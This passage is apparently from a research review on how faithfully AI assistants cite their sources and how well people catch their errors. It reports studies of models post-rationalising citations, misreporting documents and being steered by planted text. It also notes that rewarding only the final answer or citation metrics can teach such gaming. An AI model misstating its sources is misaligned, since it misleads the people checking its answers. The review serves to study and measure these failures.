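Here *p* is the probability of the original answer, and *b* is a constant. Each *v* is 1 if a particular sentence was present and 0 if it was missing, and the weight *w* beside it measures how much that sentence contributed. The left-hand side converts the probability to log-odds, because a sum of weights can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of a probability.

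Suppose "five days" has a probability of 0.9 with the sentence from section 7.4 and 0.1 without it. The log-odds fall from about 2.2 to −2.2, so the sentence gets a weight of about 4.4. If the probability stays near 0.9 whatever the software deletes, all the weights are close to zero, which suggests that the model answered from memory. Usually only a handful of sentences matter, so the fitting method favours equations in which most weights are zero, which reduces the number of rounds needed. In one example, 32 rounds were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

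Cohen-Wang and colleagues call ordinary citations *corroborative*, because they identify text that supports a statement, and their own results *contributive*, because they identify text that led the model to write it. The distinction is most useful when a model has misread its source. In another of MIT's examples, an assistant finds the size of GPT-4 in an article and wrongly reports it as the size of a different model, GPT-4o. A search for text that supports the claim would find nothing, but deleting different selections of sentences would lead to the one the assistant misread. The same technique can expose a sentence planted in a web page to manipulate AI systems.

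The method has limits. Sentences often depend on one another, so deleting one can change what the next one means. Running the model dozens of times for each answer is also slow, although *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) describes a way to learn the effects of deletions once for a given model, after which each new test takes little computation. A harder problem is that some facts in the source may also have been in the model's training data. The model may use a sentence from the source, yet give the same answer from memory when that sentence is deleted.

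### Planted words

Researchers can also add words that should make no difference. Wallat and colleagues did this with Command R+, which the company Cohere had trained specifically to answer from documents. They took a few words for which the model had cited one document, added them to another document, and asked the question again. In the cases where the model repeated the statement, it cited the altered document for it 12% of the time if that document was random, and 57% of the time if it was relevant but previously uncited.

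Those tests had no control, meaning a run with the same documents but without the planted words. Khan and Bhuyan added one in September 2026, in the study that produced the Heath Ledger example. The control mattered most when they planted words in a passage that the model already cited for a different sentence. The model cited that passage in every control run, because the researchers had selected passages that it already cited. With the planted words, the new answer cited the passage 79% to 90% of the time, which is weaker evidence of post-rationalisation than it would seem without the control.

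Their main test used passages that the model had received but not cited for the claim. They used about 500 questions from each of four sets: Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID, which draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth, which draws on the wider web. The control rate was zero, so the planted words account for every citation that moved, roughly one in seven on the Wikipedia-based questions. This is far below the 57% for Command R+, but the two studies used different models, planted different words and counted different answers, so no single difference explains the gap.

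Khan and Bhuyan also offer a more innocent explanation for their result. After they planted the words, the altered passage contained the wording of the claim, so a model told to answer from the passages could cite it without breaking any rule. They did not check individual cases by hand to see how often this explanation applied. Of the four sets, Natural Questions comes closest to a single-source restriction, because for 37% of its questions all five passages came from one document.

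Training a model to give correct answers did not make its citations more faithful. Developers often train search assistants by reinforcement learning, with a program that rewards the model when its final answer matches a known correct one. Khan and Bhuyan compared their Qwen model with Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, three assistants that other teams had trained from it in this way. The assistants' rates of unfaithful citations ranged from 1.6 percentage points lower than the original model's to 4.3 points higher. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search was 3 points less faithful than the original model.

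The study would probably have detected a change of seven points or more, but it may have missed a small improvement. It also gave all the models the same five passages, whereas the three assistants had learned to run their own searches. Still, a plausible reason for the result is that the reward depends on the final answer, so citing the wrong passage doesn't lower it. Khan and Bhuyan propose planting words during training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows them.

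### Does it matter where the answer came from?

An overseer who has found the five days in section 7.4 may not care how the model arrived at the number. Lawyers often remember a rule before they look up the statute, and their clients don't mind as long as the statute supports the rule. One could argue that agreement between a model's memory and the handbook is mildly reassuring, because two routes led to the same answer.

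That reasoning covers only the claims an overseer checks. Suppose a handbook follows common practice on 95 of 100 points and departs from it on the other five, and an assistant answers every question from its memory of common practice. An overseer who checks ten answers at random will find no mistakes 58% of the time and may reasonably conclude that the assistant reads the handbook. The five wrong answers will be about the points where this employer differs from others, which are the points staff most need a handbook for.

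Starting from memory may also affect which passages the overseer sees. A model that begins with "five days" and looks for a match can stop at section 7.4, as the employee did, and leave section 7.5 out of the answer.

Torroba Hennigen and colleagues offer some evidence on how models handle a source that contradicts what they have learned. They gave GPT-3.5 records of famous scientists, some with altered facts, and had it write obituaries from them. They then had it answer questions about each person from the obituary alone. With no sample obituaries in the prompt, 69% of the answers matched the record when the model wrote ordinary prose and 72% when it used symbolic references. With two samples, both figures were about 79%. These scores include genuine records and count omitted facts as errors, so they don't show how often the model fell back on memory. The scores do suggest that symbolic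 references made little difference on this task, even though software copied the values.

A company can test its own assistant without these methods. It can change section 7.4 to allow seven days in a copy of the handbook and ask the question again. An assistant that still answers "five" is not taking its answer from the handbook. The company can also delete section 7.4, in which case the assistant should abstain. Wallat and colleagues treat sensitivity to such changes as necessary for faithfulness. If someone alters the relevant information in a cited document, either the answer should change or the model should turn to other evidence. Passing the test on one question does not guarantee that the assistant will pass on the next, so the best questions to try are those on which the employer's rules are unusual. Passing on those questions gives an overseer better grounds for trusting unchecked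 answers than a run of successful local checks on ordinary questions.

### When the assistant finds its own sources

All these safeguards assume that the source has already been chosen. In Gemini Notebook, formerly NotebookLM, the assistant has gradually taken on part of that choice. At first, it answered from material that users had uploaded themselves. *New in NotebookLM* (Bignell, 2025) describes a feature called "Discover sources", which Google added in April 2025. The user describes a topic, and the software gathers hundreds of web pages and recommends up to ten, with a note on why each is relevant. The user can then add them to the notebook with one click.

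Since June 2026, people using Google's NotebookLM have been able to start with "loose ideas and questions", and the assistant helps them build a collection of sources as they chat (Wuellner and Bin Shafqat, 2026, *Do better research with NotebookLM*). It can search the web and add pages to the notebook. The same update gave each notebook a cloud computer on which the assistant can write and run code. If the assistant calculates a figure from two spreadsheets, the user has to check the calculation, because no sentence in either spreadsheet will match the result.

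Google had a clear incentive to make these changes. In its own side-by-side comparisons, the new version beat the old one 78% of the time on web research, compared with an average of just over 65% across the main categories. When Google renamed the product in July, notebooks were already in the general Gemini app, and the company said they would soon come to AI Mode in Search.

Wuellner and Bin Shafqat stress that users still control which sources go into a notebook, so the restriction formally remains. But someone who arrives with only loose ideas will often know too little to judge the recommended pages, and the product that recommends them will also write the answers. In the carer's leave case, the assistant could help a great deal by proposing the text of the new law. It could also propose the consultant's blog post from before the law changed, and every claim it took accurately from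 that post would pass a local check.

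## How often do answers misstate their sources, and do more sources make it worse?

A good source is little help if the assistant misreports it. Researchers measure how often that happens by splitting answers into sentences or claims and comparing each one with the passages it cites. They usually report citation precision, citation coverage, or both. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that support at least one claim in the sentence they accompany. *Citation coverage*, which many papers call citation recall, is the share of sentences whose citations support every claim in them.

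Suppose the handbook assistant gives the employee five sentences with six citations:

| Sentence in the answer | Section cited | Does the section support it? |
|---|---|---|
| You can take up to five days of carer's leave a year. | 7.4 | Yes |
| The leave is unpaid. | 7.4 | Yes |
| You can take it in half days. | 7.4 and 7.6 | Yes, both do |
| You request it on the staff portal. | 7.6 | Yes |
| Your manager cannot refuse the request. | 7.7 | No, managers can refuse in busy periods |

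The citations fully support four of the five sentences, so coverage is 80%. Five of the six citations support their sentence, so precision is 83%.

The answer leaves out the requirement of a year's service in section 7.5, but this omission doesn't affect coverage or precision. Adding the requirement with a correct citation would raise coverage only to 83% and precision to 86%, while deleting the sentence about managers would raise both to 100%. If developers trained an assistant on these two figures alone, it would learn to write less.

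Precision and coverage both rely on the "according to" test of Rashkin and colleagues. In 2023, Tianyu Gao and colleagues automated both measurements in a benchmark called ALCE. The same year, Nelson Liu and colleagues had people check the answers of four AI search engines, in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*. On average, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they accompanied. Those products have since changed or closed, so the audit is now mainly useful as a baseline.

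### Answers from a single document

FACTS Grounding is the closest thing to a standard test of source-bound answers. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes its 1,719 tasks, each of which consists of a document, a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. People wrote the requests, which include summarizing, answering questions and rewriting. One task supplies a text about federal marijuana prosecutions and asks what an appeals court concluded. The documents cover subjects such as law, medicine, finance and retail. They average about 2,500 tokens, the word fragments that models process, and the longest has 32,000. The designers excluded requests that call for mathematics, expert knowledge or complex reasoning, so the test mostly measures whether a model stays within a text that it should be able to understand.

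Other AI models judge whether each response answers the request and whether the document supports everything in it. A single unsupported claim is enough to fail the second test. The judges disqualify responses that don't answer the request, so a model can't improve its score by being vague. For example, a model asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter could reply that the company faced challenges that quarter. The company's report supports this reply, but the reply doesn't explain why revenue fell.

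*The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) kept the same tasks but replaced the three original judges with two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5. In its end-of-2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 74.2%. Some newer models scored lower than their predecessors. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0%, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, compared with 69.6% for GPT-5.

About a quarter of the best model's responses failed, but one wrong claim can fail a whole response, so the share of wrong claims could be much lower. If a response makes twelve independent claims and each has a 97.5% chance of being right, all twelve will be right only about 74% of the time. The judges also make mistakes. When Cheng and colleagues compared them with human ratings of 320 responses, GPT-5 rejected 27% of the responses that people had accepted, and Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected 17%. Both judges also accepted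 some that people had rejected. The scores are reasonable for ranking models, but a reader might find errors in a smaller share of responses than the judges did.

A model can also misstate a single document by making its conclusions too broad. For example, a trial might find that a drug reduced pain in 60 older patients over eight weeks, and a summary might say only that the drug reduces pain. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. Most of the models drew broader conclusions than those in the texts, even when the prompt asked for accuracy, and three of them did so in 26% to 73% of cases. Compared with summaries written by people, the models' summaries had nearly five times the odds of containing a broad generalisation.

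Limiting an assistant to one source does nothing to prevent this kind of error, and a local check may not catch it. If the handbook states that managers "will normally approve" a request and the assistant writes that managers approve requests, the employee will find almost the same words in the handbook and will catch the error only if she notices that "normally" is missing.

### From ten documents to three hundred

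In *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025) tested how well AI tools answer questions from a set of documents, as journalists often have to do. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States, nearly all of them news articles and legal papers. They asked ChatGPT, Gemini and NotebookLM five questions, ranging from very broad to very specific, and gave the tools 10, 100 or 300 of the documents. Of the 40 responses, 12 contained at least one error.

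The tools rarely invented names or numbers. Most errors were overconfident interpretations, such as a claim that an article was "written for a general audience" when nothing in it indicated this. In others, the tool left out who was speaking and presented a senator's opinion at a hearing as a fact about TikTok. In one of the more serious errors, ChatGPT presented a ban as American lawmakers' answer to Chinese policy, an idea that wasn't in the cited document.

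Readers who check only the cited passage can also miss that an answer left out who was speaking. If an answer presents a senator's claim as fact, a reader who opens the transcript will find the claim there and may not notice that the answer didn't attribute it to the senator.

NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers, made errors in two of its 15 responses, while the other two tools each made errors in 40% of theirs. This comparison is only indicative. The paper lists ten responses from ChatGPT and 15 from Gemini in its methods, but the reverse in its results. Only one researcher marked the errors. If the three tools were equally prone to error, NotebookLM would still have two or fewer of the 12 faulty responses about 7% of the time by chance.

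The test offers only a little evidence about how the number of documents affects errors. The most specific question concerned two court documents, which the researchers included in every sample. ChatGPT and Gemini made errors on it both with 10 documents and with more, so in this case a smaller collection was not enough to keep the answer accurate.

### Reports built from web searches

A deep research agent is an AI system that searches the web many times and writes a long report with citations. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models as deep research agents on 130 research questions. They checked whether each cited link opened, whether the page was on the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether it supported the facts in that sentence.

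Links opened more than 94% of the time for 12 of the 14 models. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, more than 80% of the citations led to a page on the right topic. But the pages supported the claims that cited them less often, from 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. So a reader who only checks that a link opens to a page on the right topic learns little about whether the sentence is accurate.

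Onweller and colleagues then varied how much searching two of the models could do. They set a maximum number of tool calls, each of which is a single use of a tool such as web search, and measured how often the cited pages supported the facts:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

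At every setting, at least 92% of the links still opened and led to relevant pages. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models found suitable pages but lost track of which facts came from which page.

The fall is too large to ignore, but there are reasons to be cautious about it. The researchers, who work at the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers, ran the models in an agent with their own instructions, so commercial research products may do better or worse. They don't give the number of citations behind each percentage in the table, so GPT-5.4's sudden drop between 100 and 150 calls may be partly chance.

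Some of their rules probably made the scores too low. When a citation came at the end of a passage, their software also applied it to every earlier sentence without its own citation, so a model could lose marks for a sentence that the cited page was never meant to support. The judge model received only 5,000 characters of each page when it checked relevance. If the support check had the same limit, it would have missed any fact further down. Such a limit would probably lower the scores at every search depth, so it is unlikely to explain the fall. The rule about earlier sentences might explain some of it, if more searching led to longer passages with fewer citations.

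The main difficulty in applying this experiment to the single-source question is that it varied the depth of search, not the number of sources. An agent could make 100 tool calls to read different parts of one long handbook. An agent that searches more has more text to keep track of, and may write a longer report or move on to more obscure facts. Any of these could increase errors even if everything came from one source.

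The judge can also make errors. In *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?*, Leung, Lumer and colleagues (2026), from the same consultancy, tested eight models as judges on a long report with planted errors. One of these errors cited a relevant page that contradicts the claim. The report stated that a Taylor series, a tool from calculus, is a finite sum, and linked to a textbook that defines it as an infinite one.

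The judges' agreement with human-reviewed labels on whether a page supported a claim ranged from 0.58 to 0.70, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Some judges were noticeably more lenient than others with similar overall scores. Support rates from studies with different judges can therefore differ by many points even when the answers are equally good.

Models newer than GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 may misstate their sources less often, and they seem to invent fewer references. In *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026), seven research agents each searched five times for older papers on how calcium binds to a protein in heart muscle. Five of them, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, invented no references, but even the best agent missed about half of the papers that experts had collected.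 The comparison doesn't show whether the references supported the claims attached to them.

### Is the number of sources to blame?

In *From Single to Multi* (Belem, Maekawa and colleagues, 2024), giving models more documents did not consistently produce more errors. Five models received between two and ten news articles or conversations and wrote bullet points on one subtopic. Across that range, the share of wrong bullet points changed by no more than about five percentage points for most models, but it rose by up to ten points for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Omissions changed more, with the models finding a smaller share of the relevant points as the number of documents grew.

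"Wrong" in this study included points that were accurate but off the subtopic or too vague, so the figures don't measure support alone. The models are also old now. Belem and colleagues sometimes asked about a subtopic that none of the documents discussed, and told the models to reply "No insights found" in such cases. GPT-4o wrote a summary anyway about 44% of the time. The models abstained less often as the number of documents increased. A large collection may give a model more loosely related material to build an answer from, while a short document makes it more obvious that the answer is missing.

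Deep research agents often pass information along a chain, in which one model summarises search results, another turns the summaries into notes, and a third writes the report from the notes. A more recent paper, *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026), traces where errors arise in three open-source systems of this kind. It compares what each step produced with the text that step had received, and counts as errors any claim that nothing in that text supported and any missing or incomplete citation.

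Steps that handled one page at a time were the most reliable, with error rates from 0.9% to 14.9%. In AI-Q, a system from the chipmaker Nvidia, a step that summarised all the results of a search made errors in 62% of its sentences. When the same system picked out passages from individual pages, 3.8% were faulty. This is some of the best evidence that combining sources is harder than reporting one, but it isn't a controlled comparison, because picking out a passage is easier than summarising and the systems use different models for different steps.

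The final reports had coverage of 58.7%, 28.5% and 7.1%. In AI-Q's reports, about 31% of the errors were claims that nothing in the step's input supported. In most of the others, the system had read something that supported the claim but failed to carry the right citation through to the report. Nearly all of the second system's errors in the final step were also of this kind. The third system, which used a smaller model throughout, often made up a precise statistic and attached it to a source that didn't contain it.

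A wrong citation is less of a problem when there is only one source. If the assistant cites section 7.4 of the handbook for something in section 7.6, the employee can search the handbook and probably find it. She may have no practical way to find the right page when a report draws on forty web pages and cites the wrong one.

Hirsch and colleagues also tested a version of AI-Q whose final step received the original passages from the cited pages instead of notes that combined several pages. Over 50 research questions, coverage rose from 64.5% to 69.7% and precision from 87.6% to 94.1%, while the overall quality of the reports stayed about the same. These figures have standard errors of two to four points, so chance may account for some of the gain. Telling the final step not to use uncited information raised coverage by about as much, so more careful citation may help as much as better evidence.

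The amount of each source that a model receives also matters. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) had a small model running on a laptop write cited briefs on 63 research topics. The sources supported 45% of the model's cited claims when it received 400 characters of each retrieved source, and 58% when it received 1,500.

Chaganti repeated the test with better sources, the papers that researchers had themselves cited when writing on the same topic. Longer extracts raised the share of supported claims from 37% to 58%, but with 1,500-character extracts the model supported its claims equally well from the wrong papers. A small language model judged whether claims were supported, but the improvement from longer extracts also appeared with a second judge.

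The experiment varied the length of the extracts, so it is only indirect evidence about the number of sources. But the two are related, because every model can take in only a limited amount of text. An assistant using forty web pages may include only a short extract from each, whereas one limited to a handbook can often read the whole thing.

These studies suggest that errors come more from combining sources, losing track of citations, and working from short extracts than from the number of sources. Limiting an assistant to one short document avoids much of this, but limiting it to one publisher may not, because an assistant like GOV.UK Chat still has to choose and combine pages.

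### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google often places an AI Overview, a summary that combines several sources, above its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, entered 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April. They split the resulting overviews into 98,020 claims and had a model compare each claim with the pages the overview cited. The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported this result to a wider audience in November.

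Most of the unsupported claims, 7.0% of all claims, appeared in none of the cited pages. Xu and colleagues call these claims "omitted", meaning that the cited pages omit them. Another 2.7% contradicted a cited page. For instance, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around it without entering orbit. For the remaining 1.4%, the cited pages disagreed with each other.

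The true rate of unsupported claims may be lower, because the researchers did not collect text from the social media and video sites that some overviews cited. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The forecasts on weather pages had also often changed by the time the researchers saved them.

But the test was also lenient, because it counted a claim as supported if any page cited in the overview supported it, and the median overview cited eight pages. A reader who wanted to confirm one claim might have to open all eight. Onweller and colleagues compared each sentence with the particular page it cited, which is probably one reason they found much higher failure rates.

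Xu and colleagues also report that in 41.9% of the overviews, every claim was supported. This figure is fairer to compare with FACTS Grounding, where one unsupported claim fails the whole response and the best model scored 74.2%. The gap is what one would expect if answers from several pages contain more errors than answers from one document. However, the two projects used different questions, models and judges, so their results can't establish how much of the gap comes from the number of sources.

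A second audit shows how much the results can depend on the choice of questions and judge. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google over three days in September. They used a specialised model to compare statements with their cited pages, then corrected the result for the model's known errors. They estimate that the pages supported only 56.7% of the cited statements they could check, give or take about 12 percentage points. Of all statements in the overviews, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, although none of the cited pages gave that advice.

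In the earlier audit, health was the best category, with support for 94.8% of claims. That category contained only 74 overviews, and the searches were trending topics, usually a few words long. Half of the questions in the second audit were longer than 30 words, and many described a person's situation in detail. Google may also have changed the product between April and September, but the two audits judged support too differently for these figures to show whether the product had improved.

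Agnoli and colleagues also measured the overviews' medical accuracy, using GPT-4.1 to grade them against a marking scheme that physicians had written for each question. Accuracy had almost no relation to how well the cited pages supported an overview (the correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), so the best-supported overviews were about as accurate as the rest. Overviews with no citations scored about as well as those with citations.

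Errors in both the support and accuracy measures could hide a modest relationship between the two, and a weak one did appear for shorter questions. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that the overviews may draw more on what the model learned in training than on the cited pages, in which case the citations would not be faithful. A simpler explanation is that support scores don't count missing content, which accounted for 89% of the marks that overviews lost for accuracy. False statements accounted for only 11%.

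## Do people catch more errors when they can check against a passage?

Models sometimes misstate even a single document, so limiting an assistant to one source helps only if readers notice the errors. In the closest test so far, people who read passages from the source caught about twice as many wrong answers as people who read an AI's explanation of the answer. But that experiment excluded people who didn't open the passages, and many people never open them when they have the choice.

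### An article, three passages or an explanation

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at Australia's national science agency, recruited 162 Americans online to check answers that a language model had extracted from three news articles about threatened animals. Each article came with five answers, on points such as where a study took place and what it found. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had told the same model to write these wrong answers and make them plausible. For example, one article reported that leaving carrion out for predators cut their raids on capercaillie nests from 53% to 22%. The wrong answer reported a 35% rise in breeding success and a 70% drop in predator sightings.

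Participants marked each answer correct or incorrect. One group could open the whole article. Another could open three paragraphs that search software had picked because they shared words with the answer. The third could open only a language model's explanation of the answer. The researchers had told the model to justify the answer, but for some wrong answers it explained why they were wrong.

| | Whole article | Three passages | AI explanation |
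|---|---|---|---|
| Average time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers caught (estimate) | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Right answers accepted (estimate) | 91% | 84% | 98% |

The differences in overall accuracy could be chance, but the groups made very different mistakes. The last two rows of the table are estimates that follow from the rows above them. If *a* is the share of right answers that people accepted and *d* is the share of wrong answers that they caught, then

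accuracy = 0.7*a* + 0.3*d*

acceptance = 0.7*a* + 0.3(1 − *d*)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3(2*d* − 1). For the group with explanations, this difference is 80.8% minus 86.5%, or −5.7 points, so *d* is about 41%. The estimates are rough because the share of wrong answers was 30% only on average. But Irons and colleagues also compared the groups on wrong answers alone, and the group with explanations caught significantly fewer than either other group. The smaller gap between the group with passages and the group with the whole article may be due to chance.

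An overseer mainly needs to know what share of the answers they accept are wrong. By the same estimates, about 9% of the answers that people accepted after reading passages were wrong, compared with 11% for the whole article and 21% for explanations. But people who read passages also rejected about one in six right answers.

Overall accuracy would be even more misleading for an assistant that made fewer mistakes. If only 5% of its answers were wrong and people behaved as they did in this experiment, the group with explanations would judge 95% of answers correctly and the group with passages only 84%. Yet people with explanations would still accept about six in ten of the wrong answers.

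People had little sense of how many errors they were missing. Their average confidence in their own judgements was just over 4 out of 5 in all three groups. Those who read explanations also trusted the AI more, rating it 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among those given the whole article and 4.3 among those given passages.

The differences between groups also depended on the kind of answer. For short facts, such as a location, accuracy was similar in all three groups. For answers that listed or summarised several points, people with the whole article did significantly better than people with explanations and somewhat better than people with passages, although the latter difference was not statistically significant. Irons and colleagues made this comparison only after the main analysis, so it needs repeating, but the result is plausible because three paragraphs may not contain everything that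 a summary draws on, and people with passages were more likely to reject such answers. A handbook assistant that combines several sections into one answer would probably cause the same difficulty.

Every participant checked answers against a single article, as a reader would with a source-bound answer, so the experiment varied the form of the evidence but not the number of sources. It counted an answer as right if it matched the article, so it could not show whether people notice errors in a source. Neutral search software chose the passages, whereas a source-bound assistant usually chooses its own.

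### Quotations without a verdict

Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested several kinds of help on a harder task. Participants judged whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate, and could research them online. The researchers also built an AI fact-checker that searched the web, picked out word-for-word quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

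Across 1,918 sentences, the AI fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for people working alone. The researchers also ran the AI many times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, people were more accurate than the AI, at 71.3% compared with 60.5%.

Human judgement can add most on those sentences, so the researchers compared nine kinds of help on them, with about 70 people in each group. People with no help were right 69.3% of the time, compared with 73.3% for people who saw the AI's search results and selected quotations but not its reasoning or verdict. No other kind of help, including search results without the quotations, brought a statistically significant improvement, so the quotations were probably what helped.

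The researchers then separated the sentences the AI got right from those it got wrong. When the AI was right, quotations raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, accuracy went from 61.5% to 64.0%, a change small enough to be chance, so quotations did no detectable harm. The exact size of the gain is a little uncertain, because the two figures for people without help average about 67%, not the reported 69.3%.

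Adding the AI's reasoning and verdict to the quotations raised people's accuracy to 86% on the sentences the AI had judged correctly. On the sentences it had misjudged, people did significantly worse than with no help. This over-reliance cancelled out the benefit. In another version, people saw one argument that the sentence was accurate and another that it was not. This avoided over-reliance, but it didn't improve accuracy either.

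The two experiments used different tasks and kinds of source, but both suggest that people judge better when they see the evidence without an AI's conclusion about it. A source-bound assistant has to show its answer along with the passage. However, Irons's participants also saw each answer first, and those with passages still caught most of the errors, so an answer may do less harm when it comes without an argument for it.

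As people gained practice, quotations stopped making a measurable difference on the sentences where the AI was unsure. The version with reasoning, a verdict and a confidence score now lowered accuracy. In this later round, which drew on the same pool of participants, people without help were right 82.7% of the time across all sentences, up from 75.1%.

Practised participants may have become good at finding evidence themselves. If so, quotations will keep helping an employee who looks up a leave rule once a year, but may soon stop helping a rater who checks answers all day. Jain and colleagues also report that the best overall system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and a majority vote of people who saw quotations when it was not. It was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 89.3% when the people saw no quotations. But the people who saw quotations took part later, and some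 had already practised, which may explain part of the difference.

The quotations in these experiments came from many websites, and every participant could search the web. The results support showing people quotations, but they can't show whether quotations from one source are easier to judge than quotations from several.

### What rewording costs

If quotations are so useful, an assistant could answer with nothing else. Worledge, Hashimoto and Guestrin (2024), in *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum*, studied what readers would gain and lose. They collected 480 questions, including ordinary web searches, requests for medical advice and questions that required combining facts. They then prepared answers with five degrees of rewording, using GPT-4, which is now an old model:

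| Degree of rewording | What the reader gets | Citations per cited sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Extracts | A list of passages | – |
| Quotation | Quotations joined by a few linking words | 1.19 |
| Paraphrase | The same information in other words | 1.33 |
| Condensed answer | Only what the quotations imply, shortened and with conclusions drawn | 1.90 |
| Free answer | Cited claims mixed with uncited ones | 1.75 |

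Thirty-one paid annotators checked whether the cited passages supported each sentence. They took over 40% longer to check a paraphrased sentence than a quoted one, although both versions drew on the same quotations. A reader checking a quotation only has to make sure that it isn't misleading out of context, but with a paraphrase the reader also has to decide whether two different wordings mean the same thing.

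Of the five versions in the table, the slowest to check took about three times as long as quotations. GPT-4 had written these answers without any sources, and software had then searched for pages to cite. They averaged 3.14 citations per cited sentence, so some of the extra time probably went on opening more passages. But the number of citations can't fully explain the difference, because answers from Google's Gemini had only one citation per cited sentence and took even longer to check.

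Answers that were easier to check seemed less useful. Annotators rated the most heavily reworded answers as much as 200% more useful than the plain extracts, but the share of sentences with full support was as much as 50% lower. One question asked whether two films had directors from the same country. The quoted version gave four statements about the films and their directors but didn't answer the question. The condensed version began with "No" and explained that one director was Argentine and the other British. Most people would prefer the condensed answer, but checking it means reading several passages and working out the conclusion again.

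Worledge and colleagues measured how long checking took, not how many errors people caught. Slower checking could also be more careful, and in Irons's experiment the people who had the whole article were the slowest but no less accurate. The usefulness ratings also did not depend on whether an answer was true, since the annotators often lacked the knowledge to tell, so an answer could seem more useful just because it was fluent.

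An assistant can give a condensed answer first, with the quotations underneath. Participants in an experiment by Bowman and colleagues came up with a similar approach themselves. They had five minutes to answer a multiple-choice question about a story of around 5,000 words, which would normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read. They could scroll through the story and ask a language model about it. One participant wrote that the most reliable strategy was to ask a question and then ask for "a quote from the passage that contains the answer". If the model paraphrased instead, participants searched the story for a distinctive term it had mentioned, such as "radium gun", and checked the surrounding text.

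Participants answered 76.8% of the questions about the story correctly with the model's help and 48.6% without it. The model alone reached 59.2%, or 66.9% with a more elaborate method. Participants also answered exam questions on specialised subjects, with no text to check against, and the model's help raised their accuracy from 57.2% to 75.4%. The gain was 28 points for the story and 18 for the exam questions, which is consistent with the idea that being able to check helps. But the tasks were very different, and the time limit had made the story questions especially hard to answer alone.

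This is also weak evidence that quotations in particular help. The results for the stories come from only four people, and there was no comparison group working without asking for quotations. Participants also learned the correct answer after each question, so they could see which strategies worked. An employee with a handbook assistant rarely gets such feedback. The strategy also had limits, as participants found the model less helpful on questions of interpretation, such as what a story's message was, where it was more likely to invent things or rely on weak hints in the text.

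### The experiment nobody has run

No published study appears to have varied only the number of sources while measuring how many errors people catch. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, compare 18 studies of how people respond to AI advice and AI errors, none of which tested one source against several. They also note that nearly all such studies measure whether people rely on an answer, while few measure whether people doubt or check it.

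Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, gave 308 people difficult factual questions with prepared answers, half of which were wrong. People relied less on wrong answers and more on right ones when the answers came with clickable sources. Explanations made them rely more on both right and wrong answers. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that sources make checking easier, whereas an explanation can make an answer feel complete without making it easier to judge.

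*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025) comes closest to testing the effect of the number of sources, but it measured trust. Ding, Facciani and colleagues invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each and rate how much they trusted the answers, which came with no citations, one or five. People trusted answers with citations more, but they trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. The study did not record whether the answers were right, so it can't show whether people with one citation were better at spotting wrong ones.

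Limiting an assistant to a single source could make its errors easier or harder to catch. A single document is easier to search, and readers gradually learn where things are in it. But when several sources disagree, the disagreement may alert readers to an error they would miss with only one. In the carer's leave case, the employee would have had good reason to doubt the handbook if the text of the new law had appeared beside it.

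The missing experiment would not be hard to run. Researchers could plant the same errors in the same answers and take the supporting passages from either one document or five, keeping the number and length of the passages equal. They would record how many errors people caught, how many correct claims they rejected and how long the checks took. Each group in Irons's experiment judged roughly 240 wrong answers, and a somewhat larger study could probably detect a difference of ten percentage points in the share of errors caught. The study would also need some errors that appear in the single document itself, to be fair to the version with five documents.

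### Do people open the passage?

Irons's experiment can't show how often people check, because the researchers excluded and replaced participants who hadn't opened enough of the evidence. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,000 American users of AI in *When Should I Trust This?*, and most said they verified answers at least some of the time.

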